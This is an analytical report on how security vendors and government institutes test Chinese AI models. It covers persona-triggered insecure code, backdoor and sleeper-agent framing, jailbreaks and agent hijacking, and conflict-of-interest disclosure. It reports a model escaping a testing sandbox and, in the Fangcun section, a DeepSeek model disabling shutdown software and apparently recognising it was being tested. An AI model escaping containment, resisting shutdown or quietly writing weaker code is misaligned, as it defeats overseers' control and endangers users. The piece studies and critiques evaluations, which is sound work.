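Detecting a 5% increase would take more than 3,000 programs in each group, while eight would be enough to detect a 130% increase. So Booz Allen's sample could have been large enough to show a real effect in Qwen3-Coder, but it was almost certainly too small to establish the 5% increase and probably too small to establish the 20% increase. The results therefore support its finding about "three of four" models for only one of them.

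Booz Allen also doesn't make clear which prompts it compared. The example beside the chart adds only that the code is for a US government agency. But the appendix lists a longer American persona, which describes classified work, names security standards and asks for hardened code. The neutral persona contains no security guidance. If Booz Allen used the longer version, it changed both the customer and the security instructions. That could explain why Claude's code improved, and it could also have led other models to write longer programs with more room for mistakes.

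The appendix contradicts itself about refusals. Booz Allen wrote 20 requests for US agencies, some about China and others about Russia. It states that every Chinese model refused the China version and completed the Russia version "in all cases". But its chart shows average refusal rates on the China-related tasks of 8% for DeepSeek, 32% for Kimi, 54% for Qwen and 80% for MiniMax, compared with 2% for Claude. The chart still suggests that Chinese models refuse such work more often than Claude does, though DeepSeek only slightly.

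Booz Allen recommends that the US government block Chinese and other untrusted models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure. It advises private companies to keep untrusted foreign models out of sensitive programming unless someone has tested them independently and continues to monitor them. It also says that the country needs better ways to evaluate foreign models, and that Booz Allen has invested in the expertise and tools to do this. Its advice would create demand for a service it sells. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but a finding that Chinese models were no worse than others would have been much less useful to the company.

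The main report is more cautious than its publicity. It calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and states that Booz Allen has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. But Booz Allen (2026) announced the report on 5 June under a headline saying that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", which sounds like deliberate concealment.

An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that wrote significantly more vulnerable code for US government users, but Booz Allen had found no change for Kimi. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that such entries do not represent its official views.

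### Hirundo's altered model

Hirundo used the most convincing scoring method of the three. It asked Qwen3-Coder to build a web app where people could register, log in and store a secret, then attacked each finished app with exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as hackable only if an attack worked, so the score didn't depend on an LLM judge's opinion of the code.

The apps for a US defence contractor were hackable 70% of the time, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. With 190 apps per customer, these rates correspond to 133 and 112 apps, and

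z = (0.700 − 0.589) / √(0.645 × 0.355 × 2/190) ≈ 2.25.

A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 40 such comparisons. Hirundo reported two other gaps. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely than those for neutral customers to let any user read everyone's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral customers. Those percentages fit 52 of 70 apps and 82 of 140, which gives a z-score of about 2.2.

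These tests cover only one task, though the title of Hirundo's post refers to Chinese AI in general. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports, citing the post's appendix, that Hirundo tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap. If the company generated all 190 apps after making that choice, the calculation is valid for that task. But the average gap across all 11 tasks is likely to be smaller and could be zero.

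The three gaps in Hirundo's summary also use different comparators and outcomes. Hirundo compares the US contractor's apps with the Chinese contractor's in one and with neutral customers' in another, while the Hong Kong result concerns leaks instead of hacking. Four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow 12 comparisons, and the security instruction adds at least two more. If none of these 14 differences were real, an average of 0.7 of them would still appear statistically significant by chance. Three is more than chance would usually produce, but the result would be stronger if Hirundo had committed to these comparisons in advance.

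Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, accepts that the gap is statistically significant but points out that more than half of the apps failed even in the best result, when the customer was a Chinese contractor. Anyone using this model would need to check its code, whoever the customer is. BaxBench's ranking counts only apps that pass a full test of their functions, but Hirundo counted every app that ran, because most of this small model's apps would otherwise have been excluded. Hirundo's results may therefore be a poor guide to larger models that write better software.

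Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, using extra training designed to make the model forget a particular behaviour. Afterwards, none of the three gaps was statistically significant. Luria presented this as proof that the weights had caused the problem and that Hirundo had fixed it.

But a gap can stop being significant without the change itself being significant. Suppose that the altered model showed no gap at all between the US and Chinese contractors, again with 190 apps each. The first gap of 11 points has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the second would have one of about 5. The test of whether the gap had shrunk would be

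z = 11 / √(4.9² + 5.0²) ≈ 1.6,

which falls short of 1.96. The other two gaps strengthen the case somewhat, because all three narrowed together. However, anoni.net found in the appendix that the altered model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and neutral customers. Hirundo's interpretation was that the effect had moved from the customer's country to the type of organisation. Another possibility is that mentioning a defence contractor always mattered.

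Luria's claim to be first is also doubtful. He wrote that neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen could show where the behaviour came from. But CrowdStrike had tested the raw DeepSeek-R1 model to exclude outside filters, and concluded that the refusals must come from the weights.

The security writer Bruce Schneier publicised Hirundo's findings but wanted more detail on how the company had removed the bias (Schneier (2026), in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*). Luria replied in the comments that Hirundo had targeted geopolitical bias and had not made the model unlearn any coding tasks. Another commenter observed that offering a "clean" version of a popular model would be a good way for an attacker to get a compromised one into other companies' software. Nothing suggests that Hirundo has done this, but customers who worry about hidden behaviour in Alibaba's weights have the same reason to test Hirundo's.

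Hirundo advertises its paid work on other models by giving this altered model away. It has since used the same method on 17 small models that help AI systems decide which requests to allow, including models from Perplexity and Cloudflare, and released the altered versions on 29 November (Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*). Each new bias found in a Qwen-based model could give customers a reason to hire the company.

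### A backdoor or a side effect?

The three firms found broadly similar patterns but described them very differently. Luria wrote that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen had found "early evidence of backdoors", which are hidden ways into a system, or hidden triggers in a model, put there on purpose. Luria compared the behaviour to a "sleeper agent", a model that acts normally until a trigger appears.

Neither firm had made that claim. Booz Allen said that the models did not generate backdoors. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. According to anoni.net, Hirundo concedes in an appendix that its study cannot show whether anyone created the gap deliberately. A reader who saw only the main post could easily get the opposite impression.

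CrowdStrike suggested an accidental cause. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that undermines national unity. Training a model to comply might teach it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then affect the code it writes. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere.

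Some experiments make this explanation plausible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests, but gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers when the system prompt concerned coding. This happened with both an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and a Chinese one, DeepSeek-V3.1, so an ordinary phrase can set off bad behaviour in either even if nobody meant it to be a trigger. But in these experiments training on bad code led to bad answers, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to bad code. No published experiment seems to have tested that directly.

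The cause makes little difference to a company whose software has a security hole. It matters more for policy, because sabotage by a developer would justify distrusting all of its products, while an accidental side effect might disappear in the next version.

### Has anyone repeated the results?

No independent group appears to have repeated any of the three studies. anoni.net looked for a replication of Hirundo's work and had found none by 1 November 2026, nor any response from the Qwen team.

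The firms built on one another's work. Booz Allen used the same basic sentence in its system prompts as CrowdStrike, along with some of the same triggers, and Hirundo borrowed Booz Allen's football fan club as a neutral customer. Two firms have reported a gap in some version of Qwen3-Coder, which is stronger evidence than a report from one. But both benefit from alarming results, and neither repeated the other's experiment with the same customers, tasks and scoring.

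Researchers who don't sell a remedy have asked related questions and found much less. *SecDrift* (2026) tested whether mentioning the customer's industry changes the security of AI-written code, and found no significant effect in either direction. Differences between models were larger and more consistent. DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because it produced code for only 43% of the prompts. The study tested mentions of industries rather than political groups, so it doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's findings about Tibet or Falun Gong.

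A much larger study shows how easily tests with persona prompts can mislead. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) examined 30.73 million Python programs from seven versions of AI models, using personas that differed by gender, country and occupation. Most of the team works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Almost any change in wording alters a model's output a little, and once the researchers allowed for this, the typical effect of country was no larger than the noise. Before that adjustment, country had seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 sets of results. The researchers found small, repeatable effects of occupation on the form of the code, but no stable disadvantage for any named identity.

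None of the three security firms reports a comparable check, which would measure how much a score varies when the wording changes in harmless ways. Booz Allen came closest by including neutral customers, such as a restaurant and a hobby photographer, but it did not publish separate results for them. If a prompt about a restaurant changed the vulnerability score as much as one about a federal agency, politics would be a poor explanation for the difference.

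*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, September 2026) reported tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B with 18 demographic personas. Security flaws followed no systematic pattern. When the prompt described the user, the share of correct programs fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points for Gemini and rose for GPT-OSS. The study used different models and personas, so it can't confirm or refute the findings about China, but it shows that irrelevant facts about a user can affect the quality of code from American models too.

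The evidence for political censorship is much better than the evidence for insecure code. anoni.net describes a *PNAS Nexus* paper in which researchers asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The refusals that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen reported fit this pattern. But a model that avoids a political question will not necessarily write insecure code for the person asking.

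CrowdStrike's main comparison would be fairly easy to repeat because the model's weights are public. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a laboratory would need about 410 responses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Choosing one trigger in advance would avoid the problem of making 120 comparisons. Running the same prompts on several American open-weight models would show whether the effect was specific to Chinese models.

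### Claims about weak safeguards

Other tests examine what Chinese models will do for attackers. In August 2026 the US company Frontier Security announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a UK AI Security Institute sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model during testing. Yaron Singer, the company's founder, said that the model lacked guardrails and so was "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

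The escape is weak support for that conclusion. Escaping may reveal a badly sealed sandbox as well as a capable model, as Irregular's tests showed. Unlike the American models in those tests, Kimi K3 did not attack outside organisations after escaping. To show that Kimi K3 has unusually weak safeguards, Frontier Security would need to give it and its rivals the same harmful requests and compare how often each refused. The news report mentions no such comparison. Moonshot and the institute did not immediately comment.

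In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation that stress-tests AI systems, tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro would refuse requests for help with serious crimes, including cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. But attacks that required little skill got past its safeguards almost every time, and one of them had circulated publicly since the release of an earlier DeepSeek model.

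This is good evidence that the safeguards in that model were brittle, and the reuse of an old attack suggests DeepSeek had not fixed a known problem. The researchers report results for only one model, so this isn't evidence that Chinese safeguards are worse than American ones. They attribute part of the risk to open weights in general, and that part applies to American open-weight models too, since a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

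### From vendor research to Congress

Tests like these have become part of the political argument over Chinese AI. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. One of its five findings is that these models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This closely matches the code studies' argument that a model looks normal until a prompt mentions certain customers.

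Besides vendors, the committees drew on documents or briefings from three companies that use Chinese models, classified briefings, and public and government research, including a joint advisory by three US security agencies. But they also consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held some of their discussions in private, so readers cannot judge how much of the report's risk assessment came from people who sell competing models or protection against Chinese ones.

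For example, the foreword states that an American AI developer, which it does not name, tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The developer reportedly found that the model could build complete cyberattack programs at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model once thought too dangerous for general release. If the developer competes with Zhipu, it gains from a warning about Zhipu's model, and the report's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. The claim may still be accurate, and the foreword adds that the US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. However, readers who don't know who ran the first test cannot assess the tester's conflict of interest or look up the test's methods.

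The committees and Booz Allen also both compare Chinese AI models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American networks bought and the government later paid billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is a reasonable argument for acting early when replacement would be expensive, but it doesn't add to the evidence that Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for Americans.

Vendors can in turn use political attention to promote their research. When Luria published Hirundo's findings in October, he cited the committees' investigation as a sign that Congress had noticed the problem. If the committees then cite vendors' tests, the committees and vendors can seem to confirm each other's claims even though neither has repeated the tests.

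### The Chinese objection

Chinese critics argue that Western warnings about security serve commercial interests. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) responded to Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, who had recommended Western models for cybersecurity-related work. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, told the newspaper that Friar's remarks could not be separated from OpenAI's business interests. He said companies should not use security concerns to discredit competitors without clear technical evidence. The article also argues that a developer's location is a poor guide to safety, and that how a company deploys a model and controls access to it matters more.

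Global Times also has an interest, because it belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper group. Its article does not discuss the three code studies, which do offer limited technical evidence. Careful deployment and access controls would also do little about flaws in the code a model writes. But Booz Allen's own data give some support to the point about location, since the safest code came from a Chinese model.

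The same conflict of interest exists on the Chinese side. In July 2026, Chinese authorities issued a security alert about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms were rapidly adopting domestic alternatives. One was Qoder, made by Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Coder had done worst in the test results Booz Allen published in June.

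## Are government tests of foreign AI models more independent?

Unlike CrowdStrike and Booz Allen, government testers have nothing to sell, but they work for ministries that may want their own country's companies to beat foreign competitors. The United States and Britain, which have published the most prominent government tests of Chinese models, are also close allies.

### What the two institutes are for

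CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI must also assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It is also the AI industry's main contact in the US government and part of NIST's effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so it helps American developers while evaluating their foreign competitors.

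CAISI also depends on the American companies' cooperation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that leading developers voluntarily agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the institute. CAISI now tests versions of closed American models without the public versions' outer safeguards, to measure what the models can do. It can test a Chinese open-weight model without the developer's help.

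UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. None of the models compared below is British, so the institute has less reason to favor one. But it too needs access to closed American models. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

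### The 2025 test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

The largest differences were in security. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, by giving them malicious instructions mid-task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

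DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happened.

Lutnick presented the results as a national victory. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement appears near the top of NIST's announcement, before the detailed findings.

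Whether American AI dominated depends on which models are compared. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and published the scores below, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
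| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 on all eight but beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the test, on six. That comparison isn't fair either, because gpt-oss is much smaller. Still, the result means that a company choosing between models it could download would have learned little from Lutnick's summary.

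### What critics said

Eric Hartford, who develops AI models, called the report a "political hit piece" (Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*). He objected that outsiders can't check private benchmarks, that CAISI had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it had looked for Chinese bias but not American bias. Hartford publishes models with their restrictions removed, so he has a stake in how people see open-weight models. He also wrote that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but it had included gpt-oss. His point about bias is fair, because a test that counts only one government's narratives can't show which country's models are more neutral.

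Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out the same week. *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (Hansen, 2025) noted that CAISI also left out xAI's Grok, an American model with a record of producing misinformation and hateful language. Leaving out a weak American model would make American models look better as a group, but nobody has shown that CAISI omitted Grok for that reason.

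Hartford's best argument is that NIST blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the open weights on a user's own computer, which does not. He said NIST did this by counting downloads in a report that warned of risks to national security. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so its findings about hijacking and jailbreaks apply to people who download the model. They may not apply to DeepSeek's own service, which could have extra filters.

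CAISI acknowledged this limitation in its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examined another Chinese open-weight model. The report also shows how two reasonable choices can both favour models from the evaluator's own country. When CAISI measured ability, it switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. When it measured safety, it left those safeguards on because the public uses the models with them in place. The Chinese model ran without outer safeguards in both tests. To compare the safeguards built into the models, CAISI would have had to switch off the American models' outer safeguards in the safety test too.

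### Results that did not suit Washington

CAISI's later reports contain several findings that favour Chinese developers. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. CAISI described the model as relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Reporting only the Chinese-language figure would have made the model look more censored. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so readers can't compare these percentages with the earlier ones.

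CAISI's finding on cost reversed. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar results; Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. This time it explained that it had chosen the comparator by excluding American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

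The same report put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI calculated this with a method from exam research, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of success (odds of 3^(460/200), or about 12.5 to 1).

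CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4's lag depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI weighted five fields equally. V4 was far behind in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, each measured by a single benchmark, but beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks. More weight on mathematics would probably have shortened the lag. CAISI limited its freedom to choose by committing to the benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek had picked its own benchmarks and reported scores on them that put V4 roughly level with models only two months old.

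CAISI also took care not to handicap GLM-5.2 with bad settings, which Intel's testers had done to AMD's processor. It used the developer's recommended configuration and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check for errors. For the mathematics tests, it also used a prompt from the developer; scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. Heres and colleagues had proposed a similar safeguard for drug trials, letting the maker of the competing drug suggest its dose.

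### Kimi K3 and the unnamed Americans

On 23 July 2026, the two institutes published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after the model's release. One part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks that measures how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The institutes named the Chinese comparator, GLM-5.2, but not the American models included in the average.

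CAISI had published ExploitBench scores for named models only two weeks earlier, so readers can make a rough comparison.

| Model | CAISI, 8 July | Joint test, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Not tested | 32.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | Not given by name |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | Not given by name |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | Not given by name |
| Leading US models, average | Not given | 76.2% |

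The unnamed models scored far higher on average than any American model in the earlier report, so they were probably newer and stronger. Kimi K3 was 44 points behind them, but only 6 to 9 points behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already on sale. That smaller gap may be slightly wider in reality, since GLM-5.2's score rose by 3 points between the two reports. The strongest models are the right comparison for a minister who asks whether America leads, but a company that wants to know how much more dangerous Kimi K3 is than the models attackers can already buy needs the comparison with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

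The second part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, which may have lowered the score of a model that needs more tokens to finish.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described its results as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. Lutnick announced only that Kimi K3 remained behind America's leading models and that the United States continued to lead. But the low score didn't support every American argument. Chinese models are less of a threat if they are poor at hacking, and Shen presented the result as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about them.

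### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

On 8 December 2026 UK AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, a test it had not run jointly with the Americans. UK AISI called Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level on its new simulated networks. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Mythos 5 is one of the most tightly restricted American models. The result is awkward for the American government, which stresses its lead and restricts access to such models.

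*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither model completed the hardest network. Two new OpenAI models had completed it in tests the institute reported the week before.

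Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equal. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 40% and Kimi's were 20%, Kimi would still match or beat it about 22% of the time when each model made ten attempts. "Comparable" therefore means that the test found no clear difference. None of the networks had human defenders, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-protected company.

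The choice of comparator again affected the result, this time in Kimi's favour, but UK AISI named its comparator and explained why it had chosen it. The institute stated that the comparator, Mythos 5 from June, was not Anthropic's most capable model. Kimi would have looked clearly behind OpenAI's newest models. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. Kimi was released in October and matched a model from June, which fits that estimate, so the December result doesn't suggest that the joint test in July was biased.

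### Does a second government help?

A joint test can catch mistakes that one team would miss, and either partner can refuse to sign an unfair conclusion. It adds much less if both partners share the same blind spots. Suppose again that half of all models are safe and that each evaluator is right 80% of the time. If two evaluators who work separately both call a model safe, the chance that it is safe is

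0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%.

If they always make the same mistakes, the second opinion leaves the chance at 80%. If they reach a shared verdict half the time and work separately the other half, the chance is about 86%.

The Kimi K3 report comes close to a single shared verdict because the institutes published one set of scores. Both institutes also depend on American developers, whose models were used for comparison. In this small sample, the joint report disclosed less about the American models than the reports each institute published alone did. The developers' confidentiality terms could explain this, but the report doesn't give a reason.

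Separate tests provide better evidence. CAISI and UK AISI both tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. CAISI judged its cybersecurity skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier. That lag is at the short end of the range UK AISI estimated for open-weight models, so on this point CAISI was at least as generous to a Chinese developer as UK AISI was. The two tests were not fully independent, since CAISI runs some of its benchmarks with Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. Matching results from a government allied with neither the United States nor China would be more persuasive.

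### Who decides what CAISI publishes?

An accurate tester can still give a misleading picture if politicians choose which results appear. On NIST's list of CAISI's work, the entries since June 2025 about particular developers' new models are about the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, with American models as comparators. CAISI did report that GPT-5 had solved three tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark by finding the answers online, which no DeepSeek model did. But a reader of the list would learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than American ones. UK AISI, by contrast, has published separate evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as well as Chinese ones.

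In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer published reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the move to the White House hoped it would bring the institute more influence and money.

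Despite the institute's general silence, NIST's list includes an entry on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August. If the institute kept publishing reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, the lack of American reports would mainly protect American developers.

### Chinese testers and missing safety results

Foreign governments have so much influence over the reputation of Chinese models partly because Chinese developers publish little about safety. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had published results by the time they launched.

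The companies may have run tests in private. The reported count also comes without an American figure for comparison, so it can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. But CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 notes that the developer had published no results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so readers had no developer figures to compare with the American government's.

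Chinese evaluators outside government have begun to test Chinese models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations in October 2026. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

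The group is Chinese and published an unwelcome result about a Chinese model, which counts in its favour. It may still have relevant ties, since researchers from the same university founded Z.ai, a competitor of DeepSeek. Nothing suggests that any such ties affected the findings.

Chinese official warnings about American products deserve the same scrutiny as CAISI's reports. The Chinese authorities' July 2026 alert about Claude Code may describe a real flaw, but it can't show that a domestic alternative such as Alibaba's Qoder is safer unless someone has run the same checks on both. Such a comparison would also be harder for a Chinese state laboratory than for CAISI, because CAISI can download the weights of Chinese models, while the strongest American models are closed. In addition, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos.

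## Does disclosing a conflict of interest help?

Companies, governments and charities will keep paying for AI evaluations, and the usual response to the resulting conflicts of interest is to disclose them. Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't prohibit anything, but it works only if people reveal their interests and readers adjust for them by about the right amount. Researchers have found problems with both steps.

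### What the rules require

Most disclosure rules come from medicine. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 5,400 medical journals ask authors to fill in a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors must list all support for the work, however long ago they received it, and other relevant ties from the past 36 months, such as consulting fees, shares and patents. ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, a journal page that reproduces the form's wording, tells authors to interpret this broadly. For example, someone writing about how common high blood pressure is should declare ties to every maker of blood-pressure drugs, even if the article doesn't mention the drugs. By that standard, an author comparing the security of AI-written code would declare ties to any company that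 sells coding models or code scanners.

The ICMJE form relies on authors' honesty, but the US Open Payments law requires companies to disclose payments. Makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies must report certain payments they make to doctors and teaching hospitals every year, according to the AAMC, an association of American medical schools. The government publishes the reports, which contained 17.07 million records from 1,833 companies in 2026 (CMS, *Data Overview*, 2026). A journal editor can therefore check a doctor's declaration against the companies' reports.

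The FDA rule *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998) covers studies that a company submits to get a product approved. The company must tell the FDA if an investigator's pay depends on the result, or if the investigator owns a patent on the product or any stake in a privately held sponsor. It must also report shares worth more than $50,000 in a publicly traded sponsor, and payments of more than $25,000 on top of the cost of the research. The interests of spouses and dependent children count too.

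Machine learning has lighter rules. Since 2020, NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, has asked authors to declare their funding and competing interests in the final version of a paper. Reviewers read an anonymous version without this section, so they cannot take the declarations into account.

None of these rules covers a security firm's blog post. The closest are the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which explain how the agency applies the US law against deceptive business practices. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to think reflects the views or findings of someone other than the advertiser. The advertisement must clearly disclose any connection between the endorser and the seller that would affect the endorsement's credibility and that the audience doesn't expect. These connections can include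 money, free products, and early access (FTC, 2025).

Two of the FTC's examples closely resemble commissioned evaluations. In one, a drug company that advertises the findings of research it paid for must disclose its funding, even though an outside organisation designed and conducted the study. In the other, an internet provider pays a testing company to compare its speed with competitors' and then advertises itself as the fastest. An AI developer that paid for a benchmark test and advertised a winning score would be in much the same position.

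But a company that publishes its own study under its own name is not presenting anyone else's opinion, so CrowdStrike's post on DeepSeek and Booz Allen's report on Chinese models seem to fall outside the endorsement guides. The general ban on deception still applies to them. Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, promotional material is deceptive if it misleads consumers into believing it is independent or impartial. A post with the vendor's logo would rarely do that, even if it never mentions that the vendor sells a remedy.

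| Rule | Who must disclose | Who receives the information | Covers a security firm's blog post on its own study? | Covers a white paper citing a test the company paid for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE form | Authors | Journal editors and readers | No | No |
| Open Payments | Makers of medical products | The public | No | No |
| FDA rule | Companies seeking approval for a medical product | The FDA | No | No |
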